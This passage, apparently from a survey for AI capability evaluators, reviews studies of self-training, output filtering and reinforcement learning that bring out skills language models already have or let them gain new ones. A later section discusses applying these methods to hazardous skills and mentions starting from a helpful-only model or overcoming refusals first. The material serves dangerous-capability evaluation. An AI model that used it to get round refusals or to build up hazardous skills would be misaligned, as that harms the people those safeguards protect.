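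| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Average attempts per kept answer | Shift in the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 2.3 bits |
| 1% | 100 | 6.6 bits |
| One in a million | 1,000,000 | 19.9 bits |
| Zero | No answer is ever kept | Undefined |

Each extra bit doubles the number of attempts needed. A computer can run a million programs against a set of tests, which is far more answers than a human expert could read. If the expert takes ten minutes to judge each answer and the success rate is 1%, each answer that enters the training set requires about 17 hours of the expert's time.

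The verifier also has to be more accurate when successes are rare. A verifier might accept 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. At a 1% success rate, 10,000 attempts include about 100 right answers and 9,900 wrong ones. The verifier accepts about 95 of the right answers and 495 of the wrong ones, so only 16% of the training set is correct. At a success rate of one in a million, practically all of it would be wrong.

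Reinforcement learning has the same problem. A common version samples a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that when every answer fails, every reward equals the average, so the rewards contribute nothing to the update. This is most likely to happen on the hardest problems.

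*The Coverage Principle* (2025) calls the probability that a model already gives to good answers *coverage*, and argues that coverage is necessary and sufficient for later training to succeed. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by rewarding models for producing a particular film quotation. A model that began with about a 3.5% chance of producing it made no progress for about forty steps and then learned to produce it, while a model that began at about 0.5% never learned.

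Those two models also differed in size, so comparing them does not locate a threshold. Clay and colleagues ran a better test by changing the starting probability. Copies they fine-tuned to make the quotation more likely learned quickly, while copies they trained to avoid it failed completely.

However, Clay and colleagues report that a model can learn something it almost never does if the reward gives partial credit, so that an attempt can score slightly higher than the last one without being right. For the quotation, they scored each attempt by how many letters someone would have to insert, delete or change to turn it into the target. For a mathematics problem, a second model gave credit for any of five parts of a correct solution.

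This is an exception to the table above, which assumes a pass-or-fail verdict. But whoever writes such a reward must already know the quotation, or the five parts of the solution, so much of what the model learns comes from that person. For an evaluator who lacks expert answers, partial credit of this quality may be as hard to get as the answers themselves.

### Does this mean that nothing new can appear?

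It is tempting to conclude that a model trained on its own outputs can never do anything new. The usual argument rests on a theorem called the *data-processing inequality*. Let $X$ be something unknown, such as the six-digit combination of a safe. Let $M$ be the model, and $M'$ the model after it has trained on its own writing. Then

$$I(X;M')\le I(X;M),$$

where $I$ is the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. A model that has never come across the combination can write a thousand essays about the safe and train on all of them, and its guess will still have one chance in a million.

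The theorem assumes that everything in $M'$ came through $M$, apart from random numbers independent of $X$. An outside verifier breaks this assumption. If someone tries the model's guesses on the safe, about one in a million opens it, and training on that guess teaches the model the combination. The combination contains about 20 bits of information, the figure in the table for a one-in-a-million success, and all of it came from testing the guesses on the safe. Filtering with a real verifier can therefore teach a model something it lacked, as well as bring out something it had, although the model learns extremely slowly at this success rate.

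Even without a verifier, the theorem limits less than it seems to, because it ignores the computation needed to extract an answer from the information. The number 8,633 completely determines its two prime factors, but few people could name them at sight. Someone who finds 89 and 97 by trying one divisor after another can memorise them, and the next time can answer in a second instead of several minutes, without having learned any new facts from outside.

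*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that classical information theory misses what a model can learn from its own outputs because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Its main example is AlphaZero, a program that learned to play games better than any human from their rules alone, without studying human play. The rules are short, yet by classical measures the trained program contains hardly any more information than they do.

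Finzi and colleagues propose a measure, *epiplexity*, of the structure that a learner with limited computing power can find in data. Among all programs that run within a time limit and assign probabilities to the data, they select the one that minimises its own length plus the number of bits still needed to encode the data with its help. The length of that program is the epiplexity, and the remaining bits count as randomness. By this measure, computation alone can create structure for a model to learn.

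They add that a high value does not guarantee that the structure will be useful for any particular task. AlphaZero also had an advantage that many evaluators lack. The rules of a board game determine who has won, so it got a correct verdict on every game without extra work.

### Sharpening

A model can score its own answers without an outside verifier. Huang, Block and colleagues studied the simplest such score, the probability the model assigns to a complete answer. They use the term *sharpening* for training a model towards its highest-scoring answers.

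A model may need training to give the answer it already finds most probable, because it writes one token at a time and the likeliest next step can lead away from the likeliest answer. Suppose the model starts the repeated-words program with a single pass 60% of the time, and then chooses equally among five slightly different programs, so each has a 12% chance overall. The other 40% of the time it starts by counting, and it then writes the same program nine times out of ten, which gives that program a 36% chance. A model that always takes the likeliest next step starts with a single pass and ends up with one of the 12% programs instead of the 36% one.

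Sampling whole programs and comparing their probabilities solves the problem. Five samples include the 36% program about nine times in ten, and the evaluator can then train the model on it. In general, the model judges answers better than it writes them because calculating the probability of a given answer is easy, while finding the most probable answer can be extremely hard.

Huang, Block and colleagues also proved how many samples such a method needs. The number depends on

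$$C=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{p(y^\star(x)\mid x)}\right],$$

where $y^\star(x)$ is the most probable answer to problem $x$. The training method that keeps the best of many samples needs a number roughly proportional to $C$. In the worst case, no method that only samples answers and checks their probabilities can do substantially better. Because $C$ averages reciprocals, a few bad cases can dominate it. If the top answer has a 50% chance on 99 problems and a one-in-a-million chance on the hundredth, $C$ is about 10,000. The paper also gives a more forgiving version, which accepts answers nearly as probable as the best one and needs much less coverage.

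These theorems assume that the model can represent the sharpened distribution. They do not show whether the most probable answer is right. Huang, Block and colleagues tested that separately with seven models on six sets of questions, sampling up to fifty answers to each question. Picking the most probable answer always beat picking one at random. For at least one model on each set, it also beat taking the most probable token at every step, but it did not do so in every case.

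The method failed in some cases because weak models gave high probabilities to wrong answers. In other cases it favoured short answers, which tend to be more probable because they contain fewer tokens, and these answers left out the reasoning that the model needed.

Training on the selected answers made some of the gains permanent. Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, became 19% more accurate on competition mathematics but only 2% more accurate on school mathematics, compared with the original model when it always chose the most likely next token. These figures somewhat overstate the gains because they come from the best version of the model during training.

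Huang, Block and colleagues also describe an algorithm that avoids the dependence on coverage by adding a bonus for exploring, so that the model tries answers it would rarely write by chance. It requires that the most probable answer be clearly more probable than any other, and that the model be regular enough that judging some answers reveals something about the untried ones. They prove a very large gain in efficiency for a simple linear model, which they describe as a stylised example. This result doesn't show that exploration would do as well with a full-sized language model.

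### The gap between writing and checking

A model can also judge its answers in words, as in Lee and Liang's self-verification. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much such judgements could help. Their *generation–verification gap* is the average score of the answers that the model accepts, weighted by how it accepts them, minus the average score of all its answers:

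$$\text{gap}=J(p_{\text{accepted}})-J(p).$$

Suppose a model answers 40 questions out of 100 correctly, then accepts 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. It keeps 32 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so 64% of the kept answers are right, compared with 40% of all its answers, a gap of 24 percentage points. If it accepted right and wrong answers equally often, the gap would be zero, and training on the kept answers would not improve its accuracy.

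Song and colleagues give three conditions for improvement. The model's answers must vary in quality, its verdicts must separate better answers from worse ones, and training must closely reproduce the filtered distribution. If training loses $\varepsilon$ points in reproducing that distribution, the model improves by at least the gap minus $\varepsilon$.

The gap depends heavily on the task. On 3,610 trivia questions, Alibaba's Qwen-2 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters answered 14%, 29% and 41% correctly, but the gap was below one point for all three. This makes sense, because a model checking a fact from memory has to remember the fact already.

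A sudoku is much easier to check than to solve. On four-by-four puzzles, the 72-billion-parameter model solved about 9%, and filtering its answers by its own verdicts raised that to about 26%. The smaller Qwen-2 models gained almost nothing from filtering. Song and colleagues suspect that those models had seen plenty of checked mathematics in training but few checked sudokus, though they formed this explanation after seeing the results. If the difference between trivia and sudoku carries over to hazardous subjects, self-checking should help more with code than with laboratory details that a model has to recall.

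Repeating the process soon stopped helping. On school mathematics problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. The chance of finding at least one right answer in many attempts also fell, possibly because the models rejected right answers that they rarely wrote and settled on wrong ones. An evaluator who sees scores level off after three rounds has learned that the model can no longer find its own mistakes, but better verdicts from outside might still raise the scores.

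In the first round, two of the smaller models improved more than the gap could explain. Song and colleagues traced the excess to the models learning the required answer format rather than getting better at mathematics. METR would call the original formatting failures spurious. Removing them makes a capability test more accurate, but it is not evidence that self-checking improved the model's reasoning.

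### How easy tasks can lead to hard ones

The formulas for filtering treat each problem separately, as if the model kept a different list of probabilities for each one. A real model uses the same weights for all problems, so training on one can change its chance of solving another.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a hard task has ten steps and the model gets each step right 25% of the time. It completes the task with probability $0.25^{10}$, about one in a million, so filtering its attempts is impractical. But it completes a two-step task about 6% of the time, so an evaluator can collect one good answer for every sixteen attempts on average.

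| Training so far | Success on each step | Success on the ten-step task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | About one in a million |
| Filtered answers to two-step tasks | 60% | About one in 165 |
| Filtered answers to ten-step tasks as well | 90% | About one in three |

After training on its own answers to the easy tasks, the model succeeds on the hard one often enough for filtering its answers to work there too. Sampling the original model, even thousands of times per problem, would probably have shown no sign that it could do the hard task.

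The example makes three favourable assumptions: easy and hard tasks use the same steps, practice on one carries over to the other, and the evaluator has a good verifier for both. Zelikman and colleagues saw something similar when GPT-J learned to add longer and longer numbers. Song and colleagues accept that mastering simple tasks could help with harder ones, but their own experiments showed only the improvement in format.

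The method also needs the model to have some chance of getting each step right. Suppose the model reaches 90% accuracy on nine of the ten steps, but the last depends on a fact it can only guess, with a one-in-a-million chance of being right. Its overall chance is then about one in 2.6 million, and further practice on the other nine steps cannot raise it above one in a million. Cai and colleagues dealt with problems of this kind by using a teacher. In each round, they gave the model the teacher's worked solutions to twenty problems at or just beyond the limit of what it could solve in 256 attempts, then resumed reinforcement learning. Afterwards the model could solve more problems within 256 attempts, but part of what it had learned came from the teacher.

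## Experiments that train on unfiltered outputs

In theory, a model can improve by training on all its own answers, right and wrong, if the sampling settings change what it trains towards or if training continues past the first step. Two studies from 2026 tested how much this helps in practice, one with programming problems and the other with no tasks.

### Ten thousand unchecked programs

Zhang and colleagues trained each of their six models on its own attempts at about 10,000 programming problems, one attempt per problem. They then gave each model ten attempts at every problem in LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 competition problems from early 2025. Three of the models are "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, and the other three are "instruct" models, which answer more directly.

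| Model | All problems, one try | Hard problems, five tries |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4% → 55.3% | 31.1% → 54.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0% → 41.5% | 16.5% → 34.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.7% → 16.2% | 0.8% → 3.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (thinking) | 69.1% → 74.4% | 73.7% → 77.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5% → 57.8% | 45.8% → 53.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1% → 68.2% | 59.7% → 65.8% |

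After training, Qwen3-30B-Instruct solved more problems in one try (55.3%) than it had in five tries before training (53.5%). An evaluator who gave the original model five tries at each problem would still have underestimated what it could do.

The test is small, so the 2.1-point gain for Qwen3-30B-Thinking amounts to about three problems and could be partly luck. Qwen3-30B-Instruct gained 12.9 points, or about seventeen problems, and also improved on an older set of 374 problems, from 45.8% to 54.3%. The thinking models gained less, but they also trained for only about one pass through the data, compared with about eight for the instruct models.

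The comparison for GPT-OSS-20B is weaker because Zhang and colleagues tested the original model without truncation and the trained version with it. Some of the gain may therefore come from the test settings. On the older problems, the trained version's pass@5 was 1.3 points lower than the original's.

For the Qwen models, they also checked whether better sampling settings could produce the same gain without any training. They ran the original Qwen3-30B-Instruct at many temperatures, and its score stayed between 41.3% and 43.5%. The trained model beat the best of these results by 11.8 points. For the other three Qwen models, the margins were 5.8, 2.2 and 1.1 points.

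### Why one temperature is a compromise

Zhang and colleagues explain the gap with their forks and locks. In this solution to the repeated-words problem, the start of the second line is a fork, where several tokens are reasonable, and the `counts` after the equals sign in the fourth line is a lock, where only one is:

```python
def repeated(words):
    counts = {}
    for w in words:
        counts[w] = counts.get(w, 0) + 1
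    return [w for w in counts if counts[w] > 1]
```

Changing the temperature to $T$ replaces each token's probability $p$ with $p^{1/T}$, rescaled to sum to 1. As an invented example, suppose that at a lock, the model gives the right token a probability of 90% and each of ten wrong tokens 1%. At a fork, it gives one approach 85% and another 15%, and only the second will solve the problem. Truncation happens after the temperature change and keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 80%.

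At temperature 1, truncation leaves only the right token at the lock, but it also removes the approach that works at the fork. At temperature 1.5, the model tries that approach 24% of the time. But the right token at the lock has only 67% of the probability before truncation, so truncation also keeps four wrong tokens, and the model makes a mistake there about 17% of the time. A real program has many locks, so the extra mistakes can easily outweigh the benefit at the fork.

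Training can remove this conflict. Suppose it cuts the probability of each wrong token at the lock from 1% to 0.05% and doesn't change the fork. At temperature 1.5, the right token at the lock then has a probability of 94%, and truncation removes the wrong tokens, so the model can explore at the fork without making mistakes at the lock.

Zhang and colleagues calculated the effect exactly for an artificial task in which every successful path passes through one fork and three locks. Training raised the highest success rate achievable at any temperature from 8.3% to 13.8%, and the temperature that achieved it rose from 0.64 to 2.09. In Qwen3-30B-Instruct, training moved probability towards the top-ranked tokens, and raising the temperature then let more alternatives survive truncation than it had before training. This result fits the explanation but doesn't prove that forks and locks account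 for the higher score. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) later defined both terms by normalised entropy in written mathematics, counting a position as a lock if the value is at most 0.2 and as a fork if it is at least 0.6.

It seems to matter surprisingly little whether the code in the training data works. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues sampled the training answers at temperature 2 with no truncation. About 62% of the answers contained no usable code, and many of the others began sensibly and then turned into a jumble of languages. Qwen3-30B-Instruct's score still rose to 48.1% after training on them. That was the best result from a hundred combinations of training length and test temperature, but 62 of the combinations beat the original model.

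This result is also a problem for the theory. Zhang and colleagues analyse a model that fits its training answers perfectly. If such a model is trained on answers sampled at temperature 2 without truncation, then tested at 0.9, it should behave like the original model at temperature 1.8. The original model should then have been able to reach 48.1% through sampling settings alone, but no setting in their sweep passed 43.5%. Either the sweep missed a setting that works, or the training had an effect that the analysis leaves out.

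### What the sweep did not test

The sweep varied the decoding settings but not the prompt. The instruct models received each problem with a short request for a Python solution, and a better prompt might have closed some of the gap. This is worth checking because in Adhinarta and colleagues' experiments with a different kind of self-distillation, the gain came from learning to reason at length, which the model could already do in its other mode. Until someone compares the trained model with a well-prompted original, we know only that an evaluator using the standard prompt would have missed the skill.

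The original model might also have solved the same problems in a hundred or a thousand tries, which a test with ten tries per problem cannot show. *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports a larger test of this kind for a method in which a separate teacher model guides the training. On the same benchmark, the model solved 15.5% of problems in one try and 29.1% in 128 tries before training. After 100 training steps, it solved 21.5% in one try and 40.6% in 128. The trained model did better at any given number of tries, but the original model with 128 tries did slightly better than the trained model with four.

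Zhang and colleagues' Qwen models improved more with five tries than with one, which suggests that their answers remained varied. Self-distillation does not always preserve this variety. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* describes a method in which the teacher copy sees a correct answer. The model's attempts became more alike, so extra tries stopped helping. Outsiders could settle whether the simpler method used by Zhang and colleagues keeps answers varied, because Apple has publicly released *SimpleSD-30B-instruct*, a model trained this way, with its sampling settings.

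### Training on text written without a prompt

Ten thousand programming problems contain a good deal of information about what a model's users want. Alemohammad and colleagues removed even that information by prompting models with only the marker that begins a text. They used base models, which have finished their main training but have not yet learned to follow instructions. The models generated up to 1,024 tokens at a time.

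They collected text at temperatures of 0.75, 1 and 1.25 without truncation, and discarded passages that shared a run of eight words or tokens with a benchmark's test questions. They then trained each model for forty passes over about 5 million tokens of its own output, and repeated the training on three separate samples. They also trained the models on the same amount of text from a public collection, to see whether any extra training would have the same effect.

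Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, improved on several benchmarks. Its scores on school science questions and on choosing a sensible ending for a passage rose for twenty to thirty passes and then held steady. It also became modestly better at writing short programs at all three temperatures. Training on the public text steadily lowered its programming score and did not improve its school mathematics score.

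Some of the gains in mathematics did not last. With text sampled at temperature 1.25, the score on school mathematics problems jumped early in training and then fell back towards its starting point. Text from the two lower temperatures produced smaller, steadier gains when the test gave no worked examples, but these gains also faded when the test included eight examples. An evaluator who tested only the final model could therefore miss the improvement. Choosing the version with the highest test score would overstate the improvement, so evaluators should use a separate set of practice problems to choose.

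The same procedure did not improve the mathematics scores of LLaMA-3.2-1B, which is about twice the size, under any condition, and its programming score fell substantially. The model improved a little on multiple-choice comprehension tests, but training on the public text often helped as much or more.

Alemohammad and colleagues take the contrast as support for *latent capability resurfacing*, their term for the idea that such training amplifies skills a model already has but cannot reliably create missing ones. They note that Shao and colleagues found a similar split in 2025, when random and even incorrect rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math but did not help LLaMA or OLMo models. However, Alemohammad and colleagues did not show independently that LLaMA-3.2-1B lacked the skills, so the model may have had them and this training may have been a poor way to bring them out.

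### Whose text helps

If self-training only brings out existing skills, a better writer's text might not help more than the model's own. To test this, Alemohammad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on equal amounts of text from four models:

1. Its own text worked best.
2. Text from Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model of the same generation, came second.
3. Text from Qwen3-8B came third, although that model is larger and stronger than Qwen2.5-7B. Its developers had trained it differently.
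4. Text from LLaMA-3.2-1B came last and often lowered the scores.

LLaMA-3.2-1B did no better when trained on text from Qwen2.5-0.5B than when trained on its own text, and it did worse on two benchmarks. The Qwen text therefore wasn't simply better writing.

They also ruled out two simple explanations. Passages that resembled the school mathematics problems helped no more than other passages. The predictability of the text did not explain the gains either. At temperature 1.25, Qwen2.5-0.5B predicted its own text and LLaMA's almost equally well on average, but only its own text improved its reasoning. Alemohammad and colleagues suggest that text helps when it is *compatible* with the model trained on it, meaning that it moves the weights in a direction that strengthens existing skills. They did not measure those directions, so they have not yet shown that compatibility explains the pattern.

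Wang and colleagues and Singh and colleagues found that models learned more from a stronger model's answers than from their own. Their results seem to contradict this ranking, but the stronger model's answers were to the tasks under test, so the weaker model could learn from them how to do those tasks. Text written without a prompt rarely shows this, so a stronger model's unprompted text is a poor substitute for the target model's own in an evaluation.

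### Gains at temperature 1

At temperature 1 without truncation, the expected first training step is zero, yet Qwen2.5-0.5B improved on text sampled this way. In *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, Light, Cui and colleagues (2026) applied Zhang and colleagues' method to a 4-billion-parameter model that repairs real software, training it on both successful and failed attempts. With unmodified sampling at temperature 1, its score on 500 test repairs also rose, from 44.2% to 47.0%. That is a difference of only fourteen repairs, so chance may have contributed.

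Neither result contradicts the mathematics, which covers only the first step, because both studies trained for many steps on a fixed collection of text.

Alemohammad and colleagues also prevented the models from ending a text within fifty tokens and removed passages that overlapped with benchmarks. Both choices change the distribution of the training text slightly, but they seem unlikely to improve a model's arithmetic.

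The training algorithm may matter more. Alemohammad and colleagues used AdamW, a common method that scales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. At the very first step, this makes nearly every update the same size, whether the gradient is large or small. In the earlier example of a model that starts by counting 70% of the time, each counting program pushed with a strength of 0.3 and each single-pass program pushed back with 0.7, and the two cancelled. If every push has strength 1 and the model sees one program at a time, the average is

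$$0.7\times 1-0.3\times 1=0.4,$$

so the commoner approach gains. Larger batches weaken this effect, and nobody has shown that it caused the gains in either study.

Alemohammad and colleagues had the trained models write their answers by choosing the most likely token at each step. Making every likely token more likely in the same proportion would not change those answers, so greater confidence alone would not be enough to raise the mathematics and programming scores. Training must have changed which token was most likely at some positions.

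### The older worry about collapse

Before these studies, researchers mostly expected training on its own output to make a model worse. Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that models "collapse" when each generation trains on text from the one before. Rare material disappears first. If a fact appears in one text out of a thousand, a sample of a thousand texts has about a 37% chance of missing it. A model trained only on that sample cannot learn the fact, and neither can any model trained on its text.

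Later work has narrowed down when collapse happens. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) finds that models steadily and irreversibly lose information when every generation trains on a sample of the same size. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when the training data is entirely synthetic, but reports that keeping real data in each generation's training set can reduce it. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard statistical assumptions, models can avoid collapse as synthetic data accumulates, even if the share of real data approaches zero. Without those assumptions, collapse can be arbitrarily fast. Some of the disagreement is over the definition of collapse. *Position* (2025) found several conflicting definitions in the literature, one of which counts any loss of performance compared with training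 on real data.

Collapse is a smaller risk for an evaluator than for a developer. The evaluator usually trains for one or a few rounds, starts from a model that has already learned from real text, and can return to an earlier version if the scores fall.

### From code to hazardous skills

Zhang and colleagues' results show that even a careful search over sampling settings can miss much of what a model can do. But fine-tuning only helped with skills the model was already close to having. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 0.8% of the hard problems within five tries before training and only 3.3% afterwards.

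Light and colleagues trained a model only on its own explanations of its attempts. They chose individual repairs that the original model had failed in all 64 attempts. After training on a single repair, the model succeeded 1.75% of the time on one and 3.29% on another. The original model may already have been able to make these repairs, but too rarely to be detected reliably in 64 attempts. A model with a constant 1.75% chance of success would fail 64 times in a row about a third of the time.

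Programming also suits this method unusually well. Developers train their models on enormous amounts of code, so at most locks the likeliest token is probably right, and removing the others helps. In a laboratory procedure, the next token may be a quantity that the model has learned incorrectly. If the model gives a wrong figure 85% of the time and the right one 15%, the truncation rule used above removes the right figure from the training data. Self-training would then make the model give the wrong figure more often. These results are more likely to apply to computer security, which is closer to ordinary programming, than to biology or chemistry.

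Training on unprompted text may also damage precise recall. Alemohammad and colleagues gave Pythia-6.9B, a model with publicly documented training data, the openings of passages it had trained on. The number of ordinary text passages it continued word for word fell from about 540 before self-training to about 34 afterwards, although its score on science questions rose by about 2.5 points. Reciting a passage is different from knowing what it says, but an evaluator testing knowledge of exact details should also test the original model.

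A model that refuses nine out of ten hazardous requests would produce a training set of mostly refusals, and training on all of it would teach the model to refuse more. Evaluators would have to start from a helpful-only model or overcome the refusals first.

Even without refusals, training on one kind of task can cause spurious failures on another. After training on programming problems, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 4.7% to 0.3% on a mathematics competition's 2024 questions, because it often wrote a block of code when the answer should have been a number. A low score after self-training is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a hazardous skill. Lee and Liang found that training on unfiltered answers can lower a model's performance, but removing the bad answers first might raise it.

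## Experiments that filter or reward the outputs

Training on good answers can raise a model's score by enabling it to solve problems it could never solve before, or by making it more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally. An evaluator needs to know which has happened. If the model has only become more reliable, sampling the original model many times would reveal the same skills, but if it can solve new problems, even thousands of samples from the original model would underestimate what someone could get out of it by training it.

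Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming.

### Giving the original model more tries

The usual test compares the pass@k of the original and trained models as k grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original model has a 2% chance of solving each of 100 problems. Training raises the chance to 90% on 60 of them and lowers it to zero on the other 40. With one try per problem, the trained model solves an average of 54% and the original 2%. With 46 tries, the original overtakes the trained model at about 60%, and with 256 tries it solves about 99%, while the trained model still solves 60%.

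Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning, using Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. They gave each model up to 128, 256 or 1,024 tries per problem, depending on the benchmark. The trained versions did better on the first try, but the originals overtook them when given tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model was ahead by about 9 points with 128 tries. The pattern was much the same for programming problems and questions about images.

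They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and tested it along the way on 821 competition problems (Omni-MATH) and 500 somewhat easier ones (MATH500):

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, one try | Omni-MATH, 256 tries | MATH500, one try | MATH500, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

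On Omni-MATH, the score on one try nearly tripled, but the model could no longer solve about 43 problems that it had previously solved within 256 tries. MATH500 is a partial exception. Yue and colleagues trained models with six reinforcement learning algorithms, and each solved between one and six more problems than the original model within 256 tries. With the algorithm in the table, that lead disappeared as training continued.

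The trained models solved few problems that the originals had missed. On the 2024 edition of the AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems, the original 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 and the trained one solved 19, all of which the original had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the original had solved 19 of those.

Some of the loss comes from a lack of variety, since a trained model tends to repeat the approaches that earned rewards. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its answers were as varied as the original's, and it did slightly better but still fell short of the original. A model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, outperformed its own original at every k, as we would expect if it had learned something from DeepSeek-R1.

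### Twenty-nine problems

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026), Du, Tang and colleagues found 29 school mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B seemed to have learned to solve, because it got them wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. When they let the original model try each problem 64 times, it solved all 29.

The problems were not very hard for the original model. Du and colleagues counted a problem as unsolved if the model got it wrong in a single answer, generated by taking the most likely token at every step. When the original model sampled its answers instead, it was right 23.5% of the time and solved 60% of the problems within four tries. The result is therefore weak evidence about problems that a model almost always fails.

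Du and colleagues also trained a related model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and scored its answers with two graders. The strict grader accepted a right answer only in the required format, and the lenient one accepted it in any format. A short period of training raised the strict score from 5.0% to 17.5%, but the lenient score changed much less. Most of the early gain came from removing what METR would call spurious failures. Du and colleagues also produced this gain without training. They strengthened a few patterns of internal activity in the original model, which raised the strict score to 19.2%.

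After another 2,000 steps of training, the lenient score had risen from 30.0% to 40.8%, which Du and colleagues describe as a modest but real gain in reasoning. An evaluator who stopped training early would have seen mainly the change in format. However, the score was based on single answers, so we can't tell from it whether the original model could have solved the same problems with more tries.

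### Moving the boundary with a teacher

Cai and colleagues report that training can make new problems solvable. They alternated reinforcement learning with training on a teacher's worked solutions to problems near the limit of what the model could solve in 256 tries. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Counting each model's failures separately, the original models had left 538 test problems unsolved after 256 tries, and the trained models solved 226 of these. The trained models also failed on 38 problems that the original models had solved, so the total number unsolved fell only to 350.

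The clearest case is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH500, where the original model solved 73.6% of the problems within 256 tries. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced this to 55.4%, and the version with the teacher raised it to 88.0%. A difference of that size on 500 problems is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The teacher supplied only 60 to 103 worked solutions per model over the three rounds. The training also needed answers to nearly 2,000 problems, and Cai and colleagues chose the problems for each round by how hard they were for the model. They compared the full method only with the original models and with ordinary reinforcement learning, so we can't separate the teacher's contribution to the gain from that of the choice of problems.

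Some of the original models' scores are also suspiciously low. In this study, the original Qwen3-8B solved none of the 2024 AIME problems on one try. Adhinarta and colleagues measured an average of 19.3% for Qwen3-8B on three competitions with its reasoning mode off, and Lee and Liang measured 62.0% on the 2026 AIME. The competitions differ, but probably not enough to explain the gap. If the test conditions lowered the model's scores, some of the apparent growth may have come from learning to cope with those conditions, and a better prompt might have moved the boundary too. Even ordinary reinforcement learning raised this model's pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 12.2% to 36.7%, a larger gain than it made with the teacher.

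Training time may also matter. Cai and colleagues cite 2025 work by Liu and colleagues in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning expanded the range of problems that models could solve. Yue and colleagues saw that range shrink as training continued, though they stopped at 450 steps.

### Combining skills

A model could also solve new problems by combining skills it already has. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) tested this with an artificial arithmetic of eleven numbers with made-up names. In some problems, the model had to apply a series of operations to a number, which suits working forwards. In others, it saw the result and had to work out the starting number, which suits working backwards.

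Krishnamurthy and colleagues taught one copy of a small model to work forwards, another to work backwards, and a third to do either at random. All three scored about 80% on problems with two to five steps. The researchers then trained them with reinforcement learning on problems with six to nine steps. The forwards model levelled off at about 60% and the backwards model at about 50%, but the model that knew both methods reached at least 95% because it learned which method to use for which problem. The researchers never saw a model invent a method.

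An evaluator could not have told these models apart from their scores on the short problems alone. The third model failed mainly because it picked the wrong method about half the time, and a few hundred steps of training with a reliable verifier fixed that. The other two lacked a method, and training with rewards did not teach them one.

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, argue that reinforcement learning can do more than this. They used biographies of fictional people to teach a model to recall facts from its training and to use facts given in the prompt. Some questions needed both skills. For example, to name the occupation of a new editor's business partner, the model might have to read in the prompt who the editor is and recall who that person's partner is.

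Cheng and colleagues first trained the model directly on worked answers to such combined questions. It got 90% right on familiar patterns but only 18% on questions involving types of relationship it had not practised. When they instead taught the two skills separately and then used reinforcement learning on combined questions, it did much better on the unfamiliar ones. Models that had learned only one of the two skills did not generalise well.

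They conclude that reinforcement learning created a new skill from its parts. A sceptic could reply that the model already answered 24% of the unfamiliar questions before reinforcement learning, so the rewards could have amplified an ability it already had. The training also used about 18,000 to 163,000 combined questions with known answers.

Models seem to need training problems that combine skills in order to learn to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) describes experiments that used reinforcement learning to train models on separate mathematical skills, leaving out any problem that needed two of them together. The models often scored above 69% on each skill but almost always failed problems that required both. Accuracy mostly stayed near zero on problems that called for a new kind of strategy.

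Training on simple combinations of problems can help a model solve more complicated ones. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models trained on linked pairs of problems, where solving one required the answer to the other. After this training, a model with 4 billion parameters averaged 69% on chains of three problems, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on single problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 78% and 58%. These scores are averages over eight tries, so they show that the models became more reliable on longer chains, but not that the models had been unable to solve them before.

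Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 5, 7 and 2 can make 40 as $(3+5)\times(7-2)$. After reinforcement learning, models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on, and found solutions with unfamiliar structures. They remained weak at solutions nested to the right, such as $3+(5\times(7-2))=28$. Park and colleagues point out that pass@k would not have revealed this, because it counts solved problems regardless of how the model solved them.

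Linked problems are easy to produce from simple problems that already have answers. An evaluator could therefore build a series of increasingly hard programming or mathematics tasks without an expert demonstration of any of them, although someone has to know which skills the final task combines.

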